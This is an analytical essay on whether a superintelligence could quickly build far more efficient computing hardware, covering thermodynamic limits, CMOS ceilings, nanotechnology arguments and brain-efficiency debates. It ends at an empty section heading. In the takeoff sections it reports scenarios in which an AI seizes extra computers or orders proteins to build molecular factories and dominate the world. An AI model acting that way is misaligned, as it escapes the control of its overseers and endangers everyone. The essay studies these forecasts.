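# Would superintelligence quickly build far more efficient computing hardware?

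## The claim and the energy scale it is measured on

A computing substrate is the physical material that carries out a computation, such as neurons in brains or silicon CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistors in nearly all present computers. Some writers on AI expect a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks, to soon replace silicon with hardware that does far more computation per joule of energy. Candidates include circuits that recover the energy of their own signals and computers made of moving molecules. The same power supply could then run more AI, which could speed up takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or let AI advance further by the end of it.

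Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a strong version of the idea in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They draw on the work of Eric Drexler, who in 1992 analysed machines in which every atom has a planned position, including computers built from diamond rods. They write that turning such designs into working machines looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect the experiments and tests to take very long. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who predicts that molecular nanotechnology, the general name for Drexler's kind of manufacturing, would likely arrive a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs starts inventing things.

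Neither statement is about computers alone. Applied to computers, the argument has four steps:

1. Physics leaves room for computing that is far more efficient than today's.
2. Someone could actually build a device that uses that room.
3. A superintelligence would design and build such devices within days to a few years.
4. Having them would make a real difference to takeoff.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves illustrate the gap between the first and second steps when they point out that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is easy to describe and harder to make. On the third step, Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. When a technology arrives depends on both. The fourth step can fail because a takeoff that runs on better software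 might not need new hardware.

The first step is the one where physics supplies numbers.

### Where the energy goes in a present chip

Hardware efficiency is usually measured in FLOP per joule, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic operations on numbers) a machine does with one joule of energy. A watt is a joule per second, so a chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 1,000 watts does 10^12 per joule. The figure means little without the precision of the numbers, because multiplying shorter numbers takes much less circuitry. A 4-bit number (FP4) has at most 16 possible values, and a 16-bit number (FP16) has about 65,000.

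A CMOS circuit represents a bit as a voltage on the small capacitance C of a transistor's gate and the wire leading to it. To write a 1, the power supply delivers a charge CV at voltage V, which takes energy CV^2. Half of that energy turns into heat as the capacitor charges. The other half stays on the capacitor until the circuit writes a 0, when it turns into heat too. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) gives a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads and a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules for a state-of-the-art transistor (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules).

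Wires account for much of the energy a chip uses. On-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022 because making a wire thinner has little effect on its capacitance per unit length. At 0.7 volts, charging half a micrometre of wire takes about as much energy as switching one transistor. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, think it likely that wires have become the main source of energy loss. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that wires and transistors each account for roughly half.

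Moving data to and from memory loses energy in largely the same way, but over longer distances. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation (a femtojoule is a thousand attojoules), 600 for sending one bit across a chip, and about 5,000 for reading one bit from external memory. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations on it. AI chips spread that energy over many operations by reusing each number after fetching it.

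Leakage is the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected it to become the largest source of energy loss. At 10 nanoamps per transistor, a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as NVIDIA's H100, would lose 520 watts to leakage. Manufacturers then moved to transistors with a fin-shaped channel, which leak orders of magnitude less. Ho and colleagues conclude that leakage is negligible for their purposes as long as the supply voltage does not drop too far.

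### Landauer's principle

Engineers can hope to shrink all of these losses. Thermodynamics puts a floor under one kind of step only, the erasing of information. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel gets the floor almost directly from the definition of temperature, which is the exchange rate between energy and entropy. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Reset it to 0 regardless of what it held, and it has one. Its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must take up at least that much, and at temperature T the price in heat is

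E = kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10^-23 J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J.

This is the Landauer limit at about room temperature. One joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Rolf Landauer's analysis, from around 1960, found that the minimum of kT ln 2 applies only to logically irreversible operations, meaning those whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs. John von Neumann had reputedly thought that every elementary operation on a bit must dissipate at least this much energy, as *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* recounts. A NOT gate is reversible because its output determines its input, but an AND gate is not, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. Moving a bit from one place to another destroys no information, so the minimum does not apply to it, and a computer that could undo each of its steps could in principle run below the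 limit.

Experimenters have tested erasure on single bits. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes a case in which the bit is the spin of a molecular magnet. A magnetic field lowers the barrier between the two spin states until the spin spreads over both, and removing the applied fields then locks it into one of them. But Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues stress in their review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), that practical erasure gives off much more heat than the Landauer bound.

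Part of the reason is reliability. An energy barrier of height E keeps a bit in its state, but thermal motion can carry it over the barrier with a probability of very roughly e^(-E/kT) per attempt. If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is about one half, and the memory is useless. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that dependable logic needs at least about 100 kT per switch in practice, or 0.4 attojoules. Present transistors dissipate 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, or roughly 7,000 to 12,000 kT. Riedel says that in this regime other losses far exceed the loss required by Landauer's principle, so it isn't yet worth redesigning the logic to avoid that loss.

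### How far conventional chips could go

How much of the distance down to Landauer could ordinary chips cover? Ho and colleagues considered chips that go on erasing bits and turning the energy of each signal into heat. Having dismissed leakage, they were left with transistors and wires:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V^2).

Q is the energy of one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the supply voltage.

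For N, they start from an efficient 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which uses 368 transistors. They round this down to 300 and suppose that a tenth of the transistors switch in any one operation, which gives 30. Real chips also need control logic, so the top of their range is 3,000. Q ranges from 0.03 to 1 attojoule, based on earlier estimates of the lowest energy at which a switch stays reliable. (They give 4 × 10^-21 joules as the value of kT ln 2, but this is the value of kT. The error doesn't affect the range for Q, which is based on the earlier estimates.) Wire lengths range from 12.5 to 190 nanometres per switch, compared with about 240 today, and voltages range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

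With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistor and wire terms each come to about 0.05 femtojoules. Drawing the values at random many times gives a somewhat worse answer, because a high value for either term is enough to make the total high. The paper's central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules per operation. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

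The H100, the leading chip when Ho and colleagues wrote, had no FP4 mode. To compare it with their FP4 ceiling, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision in bits, so an FP16 operation uses 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. This makes the ceiling 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieved. In their summary of the paper, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000-fold.

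Accelerators now have FP4 modes, so the conversion is no longer necessary. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement (2026) describes a chip that does over 10^16 FP4 operations per second within 750 watts, or about 1.3 × 10^13 per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 3.5 × 10^16 per second. (The more prominent figure of 5 × 10^16 relies on skipping zeros.) Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts for Rubin, which gives 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins gives 1.4 × 10^13, including the rest of the site's power use. These are all peak speeds, and real workloads achieve less. The central estimate of the ceiling is 300 to 350 times higher than these peak efficiencies, with a range of about 60 to 1,800 times within one standard deviation.

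The room for improvement has grown since 2023 because of the squared-precision assumption. It implies that a chip should become 16 times more efficient in going from FP16 to FP4, but Rubin's gain is just under ninefold. In FP16, Rubin does about 1.7 × 10^12 operations per joule, only a quarter more than the H100, and measured that way the room has shrunk from 207-fold to around 170-fold. Most of the recent progress in peak efficiency has come from using shorter numbers, and 4-bit numbers leave few bits to drop.

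Even so, a few hundredfold is a large gain. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that pace, a 300-fold gain takes about 22 years. A superintelligence that achieved it in two years, still using silicon, would have improved efficiency about 11 times as fast.

### Why other estimates of the floor are higher

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives CMOS less room to improve, with a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. That is nearly 500 times the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, whom the paper cites for its figure, along with a 2019 article. The paper doesn't give the precision of the operation, but it can't be 4 bits, because Maia 200 already needs only 75 femtojoules for an FP4 operation.

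Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2019) hint at what such a figure counts. They include a chart of "CMOS Limits" and put the best neural-network accelerators of the time at 500 to 1,000 femtojoules per 8-bit operation, calculated by dividing a whole chip's power by its speed. That includes the energy used by control circuits and data movement, whereas Ho and colleagues start from a bare multiplier and add a limited allowance for overhead.

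The bigger difference, though, seems to be in the transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues count thousands of switching events in one digital multiply-accumulate (a multiplication plus an addition to a running total). If there are 3,000, at 30 to 50 attojoules each, they use 90 to 150 femtojoules, which is roughly the 100-femtojoule floor. At the reliability limit of 0.4 attojoules each, the same 3,000 events would use 1.2 femtojoules before wires are counted. That is close to the ceiling of Ho and colleagues after allowing for 8 bits rather than 4. On this reconstruction, the higher floor applies to arithmetic with transistors roughly as they are now, and the lower one to arithmetic with transistors near the thermal limit.

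Whether the energy per switch can fall a hundredfold depends mainly on voltage, because the energy is proportional to the voltage squared. The gate that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated would take 0.6 attojoules at 0.1 volts, the bottom of the range that Ho and colleagues allow. But Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 volts to limit leakage and another 0.3 to deliver enough current. At 0.5 volts, the same gate takes 16 attojoules, about half of what it takes now. If that estimate is right, nearly all of the 300-fold gain would have to come from smaller transistors and shorter wires, and the central figure looks optimistic.

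Gains beyond the CMOS ceiling need reversible circuits, analog arithmetic, computing inside the memory or engineered nanomaterials, all of which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out. For devices that still erase bits, the next limit is the Landauer limit, and converting it into operations per joule requires a guess at the number of erasures per operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts this at about 10 for 8-bit numbers, because an operation that turns two numbers into one erases 8 bits, plus a few for intermediate results. A circuit that discards the result at every gate erases far more, and at 300 erasures per operation the limit allows 30 times fewer operations per joule. The table uses both counts, at 300 kelvin, with FP4 figures for the first two rows.

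| | Energy per operation | Operations per joule | Multiple of Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 (2026), peak | 75 fJ | 1.3 × 10^13 | 1 |
| CMOS ceiling, central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 0.2 fJ | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 350 |
| Landauer limit, 300 erasures per operation | 0.0009 fJ | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 90,000 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 0.00003 fJ | 3.5 × 10^19 | about 2.6 million |

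## The case for a rapid leap to new hardware

People who expect a superintelligence to quickly surpass the limits of conventional chips usually begin their argument with living cells, which already run on molecular machines.

### From cells to diamond rods

Yudkowsky and Soares argue about molecular machinery in general, and computers are a small part of their supplement. Some steps in their argument apply to computing, but others concern only materials or manufacturing.

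Cells prove that molecular machines can work. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside neurons, walks along fibres at up to 200 steps per second. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, has a rotor that turns as protons flow through it. Many algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that double in number in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which string amino acids together into whatever protein their RNA instructions specify. Ribosomes can even make other materials indirectly, because some of the proteins they build are enzymes that help assemble bone and wood. These examples show that small machines can build a great variety of things from cheap ingredients, including more of themselves, but they don't show how much computing such machines could do per joule.

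The argument about computing begins with a 1959 lecture on miniaturisation by the physicist Richard Feynman. He allowed 100 atoms per bit and calculated that all the books in the world, about 10^15 bits, would fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses only about 50 per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his cube with a two-terabyte memory card, which holds 1/57 as much in a storage element they put at 0.6 millimetres a side. (If the element is a cube, it is about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's.) They take the lecture as evidence that simple physics plus an example from biology can forecast engineering decades ahead. Feynman's estimate did so for storage density, but it doesn't cover the energy a computer needs per operation.

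If biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible, why has evolution not come closer to the physical limits in a few billion years? The answer that Yudkowsky and Soares give is that evolution searches badly. It works by small changes to existing designs, and each change has to pay for itself before the next one comes. Even a good mutation usually fails. One that raises reproductive fitness by 3%, which is a lot, has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population rather than dying out by accident. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. For a population of 100,000 that comes to 768 generations. (For a million they give 2,763, but the formula gives 921. Their figure fits an advantage of 1%.)

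Evolution has far more trouble spreading changes that help only in combination. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, each present in a tenth of the population. One animal in 100,000 has all five, and sexual reproduction soon breaks up the set. In the giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and climbs back up, fifteen feet in all, because the giraffe inherited a route that was short in fish. Rerouting the nerve would take several changes at once, none of them useful alone, but an engineer could quickly make them all together.

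This is a good explanation of why biology leaves so much undone, and it gives engineers reason to expect machines that beat cells, but it applies poorly to computers. New hardware has to beat silicon chips, which engineers designed with foresight and with as many simultaneous changes as they liked. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons. So even if evolution left brains far from the physical limits, which others dispute, that wouldn't show that chips have as much room for improvement. Evidence that new hardware can improve on chips has to come from calculations like those of Ho and colleagues.

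Evolution also builds with a weak material. Strong covalent bonds run along a protein's chain, but much weaker attractions fold the chain and hold it in shape. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the energy of a carbon–carbon bond at about half an attojoule and say the folding attractions are at least ten times weaker, possibly hundreds or thousands of times. Half an attojoule is about 120 times the thermal energy, kT, at room temperature, so random thermal motion almost never breaks the bond. A contact ten times weaker has about 12 kT, and one a hundred times weaker has about 1 kT. Such contacts break and re-form constantly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this looseness suits evolution, because a random change to a loosely held molecule often produces a slightly different molecule that still works. A designer doesn't need this looseness and could build in diamond, where every carbon atom bonds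 to four others. They concede that diamond has the drawback of breaking all at once.

Stiffness matters much less to an electronic computer than to one with moving parts, which must hold their shape while thermal motion shakes them. The point about proteins mainly supports the claim that better materials are possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares work through a medical example. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell around a diamond or corundum pressure vessel a micron across. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as the natural cell. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that this exact design would fail and very likely that it is not the best one, but they use it to gauge how far biology is from the limit.

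The part of the argument that directly concerns computers begins with Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). The book explores mechanosynthesis, the making and breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. One of its sixteen chapters contains a design for a computer made of sliding molecular rods, with gates, registers, memory, a clock, a power supply and cooling.

Yudkowsky and Soares read *Nanosystems* as a cautious lower bound. Drexler chose diamond rods, they write, because mechanical parts were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronic ones, not because he thought they were the best possible. His rough sketch of a manipulator arm needed millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design needed 2,596. He assumed a single radiation strike would disable a machine, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Four years after the book, he and the cryptographer Ralph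 Merkle estimated that a reversible design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, although Yudkowsky and Soares note this analysis was less careful.

A lower bound of this kind applies to how well the machine would perform once built, not to how long building it would take. Drexler covers routes to the first machines separately, in two chapters that follow fourteen on physics and design. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, found one exception to the book's cautious assumptions, which was debugging. Drexler assumes that a failed component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. That is generous, because faults can be intermittent. Yudkowsky added that programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. These design difficulties were his main reason for thinking that nanotechnology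 might arrive gradually.

### From ribosomes to molecular factories

Building Drexler's machines requires tools nearly as small and precise as the machines themselves, and nobody has such tools. Yudkowsky and Soares propose starting with ribosomes, which would build proteins not found in nature from genes written by a designer. Some of these proteins would position and join molecules other than amino acids, as the enzymes behind bone and wood already do. The products would include small tools made of stronger materials, and those tools would make smaller and more precise ones. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it almost certain that genomes could, directly or indirectly, produce tiny actuators able to handle individual atoms. Evolution would not have found such an actuator even if it is fairly easy to make, because a partly formed one would be no use to a cell.

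*Nanosystems* describes a similar progression in stages. Development starts with molecular building blocks, which either come together through random thermal motion or are placed mechanically. Next come simple machines that work in solution, then inert environments and diamondoid materials, which are stiff, densely bonded carbon structures like diamond. Each stage relies on machines from the one before, so a problem at an early stage delays all the later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the progression in a few sentences and don't design any of its stages. This is the least developed part of their argument, even though the timing depends on it.

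They argue from speed of thought rather than from specific designs. They expect machine superintelligences on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that rate, a year of thinking takes 53 minutes, and a fifty-year research career fits into two days. They say Drexler's factories would double in number every hour, and they consider even that figure conservative. If the first factory weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, fifty doublings would produce a kilogram of factories in a little over two days. Experiments would be the only slow part left, and they expect those to be a minor hindrance.

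They call this their best guess and acknowledge that early smarter-than-human AIs might not manage it. They don't base their wider argument about AI on it.

A factory that places atoms to order could make processors as readily as anything else, so a general argument about manufacturing also applies to computing. But relying on such a factory makes the argument more demanding than it needs to be. A superintelligence that only wanted more operations per joule might not need diamond machinery. It might get there sooner with reversible silicon circuits or better analog memory, for example. The supplement's case for speed would then matter less than how hard those devices are to design and make.

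### Faster computers as the engine of takeoff

Yudkowsky wrote about fast hardware almost thirty years before the supplement, and its role in his account of takeoff has changed since. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he asked, if computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers are doing the research? He quotes the question in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of the blog posts in which he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in 2008.

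By 2008 he found this "horrifyingly naive", but he still thought it a good illustration of feedback, and he worked it out. Let s be the speed of computers and y the amount of time that researchers have experienced. Suppose that speed depends on how long researchers have worked, so that s = e^y in suitable units. As long as the researchers are people, y keeps pace with the calendar and speed grows exponentially. Now suppose that the researchers are emulations, software copies of human brains, and that they run on the chips they design. Their time passes faster as the chips improve:

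dy/dt = s = e^y, and therefore y = −ln(C − t).

Here t is calendar time and C is a constant. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. A rougher calculation in steps gives the same result. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second takes another 18 months of the researchers' time, or nine calendar months, and the third takes four and a half calendar months. The infinite series adds up to 36 months.

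Yudkowsky did not expect infinite speed, since physics sets limits. He argued that one can make the same substitution in any curve for hardware progress, replacing human engineers with faster emulated ones. If chips would stagnate for ten years with human engineers, emulated engineers running at 100 times human speed would get through the stagnation in five weeks.

The scenario depends heavily on its assumptions. The emulations need robots and sensors that speed up along with the chips. If those lag, Yudkowsky says, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'. Hanson objected that the model left out items that even the simplest standard growth models usually include. Yudkowsky himself called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He also doubted that faster computers help human engineers much. He guessed that with machines from ten years in the future, Intel's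 designers might double chip performance every 17 months instead of every 18. Feedback is strong only when the researchers run on the hardware they are improving, as an AI researcher would.

*Total Nano Domination* adds molecular computers to this loop. In its scenario, nanotechnology is already widespread when one group produces the first working emulations, a day ahead of its rivals. The emulations start at 10,000 times human speed. Within an hour, which is about a year for them, they raise that to 100,000. The next hour gives them more than ten years, enough to reach a million and start work on enhancing their intelligence. The takeoff lasts only hours because the new hardware already exists when it begins. If the emulations had come first, while computers could run them at only a hundredth of human speed, the same one-day lead would have given the group no special advantage.

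The argument also relies on molecular manufacturing to put new hardware into use quickly. When a laboratory today demonstrates a device that is 50% better, selling it requires building a new factory, and many such advances go no further. A group with its own molecular factories could rebuild its computers at once, so it could use even small improvements right away in its research.

Yudkowsky did not believe in this scenario. He expected that someone with such powerful computers would create an AI by brute force before anyone perfected emulations. The post gives no figure for the computers' efficiency. When a reader asked for operations per cubic centimetre, the closest answer in the comments was a guess that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be plenty.

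### Faster computers as a product of takeoff

Five days later, Yudkowsky (2008) gave hardware a smaller role. *Hard Takeoff* called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor" and attributed a fast takeoff mainly to an AI that rewrites its own algorithms and thereby gets better at rewriting them. In a chapter that circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky 2006) before appearing in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he had already given this recursive self-improvement as his main reason to expect a fast takeoff.

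*Hard Takeoff* focuses on hardware that already exists. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose progress had slowed greatly could rent or seize more computers. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but he thought that could be enough to set off rapid growth. He noted that brains in the human lineage grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He also suspected that people were using their computers badly. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so a midsize cluster with the right software might think much faster than a person. Writers on takeoff call such unused capacity a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky declined to put dates on any of this because too many bottlenecks and sudden gains would affect its course.

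*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the clearest sequence of steps leading to new hardware. It sketches three outcomes, which differ in how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. In the fastest, the AI first rewrites its software and acquires more of the computers that already exist, "without the need to build new chip factories first". By the time those gains run out, it is smart enough to predict how proteins fold. It sends DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise results within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build improved equivalents of ribosomes. "Shortly afterward" it has molecular nanotechnology and starts making much faster processors. In this account, new hardware comes last and extends a takeoff that began with software, after the AI has far surpassed people.

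Yudkowsky does not say how long "shortly" is, and he warns that any concrete scenario brings in many extra assumptions. During a 72-hour wait for a delivery, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 82 years to think, so thinking would add almost no delay. The total time would depend mainly on how many rounds of ordering and testing have to follow one another. At three days each, three rounds would take nine days and 300 would take about two and a half years.

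Part of the scenario has since come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict the structures of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments determine them, but no molecular factories followed. This hardly refutes Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and nothing like a superintelligence. It does suggest that predicting protein structures was an early step towards such factories. Designing new proteins that work together as an assembly machine is a different problem, and Drexler had already distinguished prediction from design in his 1992 book.

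Hanson had already pointed out the same gap in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, remarking that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can also copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would already have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky did assume that much intelligence, so they disagreed less about ribosomes than about how much such a mind could know before it had built anything.

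### Which technology brings the other

The classic texts sometimes put nanotechnology before advanced AI and sometimes after it. Self-Aware Systems' *Foresight Vision Talk Self Improving AI and Designing 2030* (2007), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, allows for both. If molecular manufacturing came first, computers built with it would be fast enough for brute-force methods such as modelling the human brain directly. If AI came first, it would solve the remaining problems in molecular manufacturing. Either way, he expected the second technology within a few years of the first. That is close to Cotra's forecast of a year or two, and much slower than the 2013 forecast of "shortly afterward".

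Hanson suspected that fully automated molecular manufacturing might require full AI, because manufacturers rely on a great deal of skilled labour and often do not fully know how they achieve the quality they do. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler treated automation as a problem for design software. His chapter on manufacturing systems discusses languages for describing shapes, compilers, and programs that work out the sequence of assembly steps for a product. These computer-aided design tools would let engineers specify a machine of many parts without placing each atom by hand. They would be useful once a molecular factory existed, but the first factory would still have to be developed in stages, starting from proteins.

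## The case that brains and conventional chips are near their limits

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that brains use energy inefficiently. He wrote that ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, but that it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before the next spike. He concluded that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature.

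Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has worked on graphics chips and neural networks, quotes this passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and thinks it is wrong by several orders of magnitude. He had explained in an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency* (2022), why the brain's efficiency matters for takeoff. If brains are a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware can improve roughly a millionfold after it matches them. That might take two decades at the usual pace, and an AI doing the research could do it much faster. But if brains are already near the limit, hardware that matches them will have little room left to improve.

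### Cannell's energy budget

Cannell starts with the energy of a reliable bit, which he takes to be 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. This is about 39 kT at room temperature, less than half of the 100 kT that Mamaluy and colleagues consider necessary in practice. He chooses this figure because the Landauer limit, 0.018 eV, is far too little for a reliable bit, and even at 0.1 eV a bit fails about once in a hundred operations. He gives the error rate at 1 eV as 10^-25. The usual formula, e^(-E/kT), gives about 10^-17 at 1 eV and requires 1.5 eV for an error rate of 10^-25, but the difference hardly matters here.

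A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, does more than switch a bit. In Cannell's account, each incoming signal is multiplied by the synapse's strength. The multiplication is analog, so the size of the result depends on how many charged particles flow. A count of N particles varies at random by about √N. To distinguish the 256 levels of an 8-bit number, that variation must be smaller than N/256, so N must be at least 256^2, or about 65,000. Cannell puts the requirement at about 100,000. Each particle takes somewhat under 0.1 eV, so one multiplication takes about 6,000 eV, or a femtojoule. Cannell says roughly 100,000 ions also enter the receiving neuron in a typical transmission. On this view, the ions that Yudkowsky counted as waste are used to carry out the multiplication.

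The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles. Cannell supports that choice with research on artificial neural networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection while they learn. But the measurements he cites from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, suggest about 5 bits per synapse, and a 5-bit multiplication needs only about 1,000 particles. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the precise ones use so much more energy that they largely determine the average energy use.

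The brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, and each passes on a signal every two seconds. Each signal takes one to ten multiplications, so the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second. The minimum power for that is 0.1 to 1 watt.

Moving bits along wires also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. Each tile uses 0.1 to 1 eV to hold a bit and pass it to the next. That comes to 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and wires on real chips fall in this range. For all the brain's fibres, carrying an average of 10 bits a second each, he estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size.

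Cannell applies the same reasoning to graphics chips. In 2021 they used a few hundred electrons per switch, when one might be enough. After allowing for wires, he estimated that they were one to two orders of magnitude from their limit. Graphics chips also use a lot of energy to fetch data from memory. Reading every connection of a brain-sized network from memory three centimetres away takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing so 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts. A brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data. Cannell expects the remaining gains to come from chips that copy the brain's layout.

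In the 2023 essay, Cannell extends the claim to cells. He says they copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least possible energy, so no superintelligence could make much more efficient molecular machines. Parts of this have support. For example, *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* reports that bacterial sensing runs close to the Landauer limit. But a cell that senses efficiently may not do everything else efficiently, and its efficiency at copying DNA is weak evidence of how efficiently some other machine could multiply numbers.

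Cannell's case for a slow takeoff also depends on software having limited room for improvement. He argues that the room is limited, since neural networks have become more capable mainly because their makers used more computation to train them. If he is right, an AI that rewrote its own code would gain little, and it could not make up the difference with better hardware. He still expected smooth but "crazy transformative" progress leading to a singularity around 2048.

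### Storing energy and wasting it

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil (2023) accepted that a reliable bit requires a lot of energy but argued that erasing the bit need not turn all of that energy into heat. Cannell had taken his formula from a paper by Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing. Frank assumes in the section containing the formula that a circuit loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, but he explains later in the paper that a circuit can recover part of it. Only about kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the erasure.

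The energy barrier that holds a bit in its state has to be tall while the bit is in storage, but a device can lower it slowly, nudge the bit into the 0 state and raise the barrier again. In principle the device gets back the energy it spends moving the barrier.

The heat released in erasing a bit depends heavily on how the device does it. In *Refining Landauer's Stack*, Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) examined procedures whose control sequence is the same forwards and backwards, such as lowering a barrier and then raising it in exactly the reverse way. For these procedures, the heat far exceeds the Landauer limit and grows without bound as the error rate falls. Getting near the limit requires a sequence that differs when run backwards. DaemonicSigil is therefore right that physics permits reliable erasure with little heat, but ordinary chips don't attempt it, and they lose all of a bit's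 energy, as Cannell assumes.

DaemonicSigil's second objection was that a machine need not multiply in analog form. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases at most 16 bits, which at 0.02 eV per bit comes to 0.32 eV. Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV is almost 20,000 times as much.

That comparison gives the digital circuit a large advantage because it assumes the circuit erases nothing during the calculation, whereas a conventional multiplier erases information at nearly every gate. Ho and colleagues allow 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation. If the number grows with the square of the precision, an 8-bit operation would need 120 to 12,000. At Cannell's 1 eV per switch, a conventional digital multiplication would therefore take 120 to 12,000 eV before counting wires. His figure of 6,000 eV is in the upper part of that range, so it is believable for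 conventional hardware but a poor estimate of the physical limit.

It isn't a law for analog hardware either. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that compute by letting a physical system settle into equilibrium. If the inputs change infinitely slowly, running such a network takes no minimum amount of work, and only writing its parameters unavoidably takes work, a few kT each. A brain, however, has to respond within a fraction of a second.

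### Is a wire a row of tiles?

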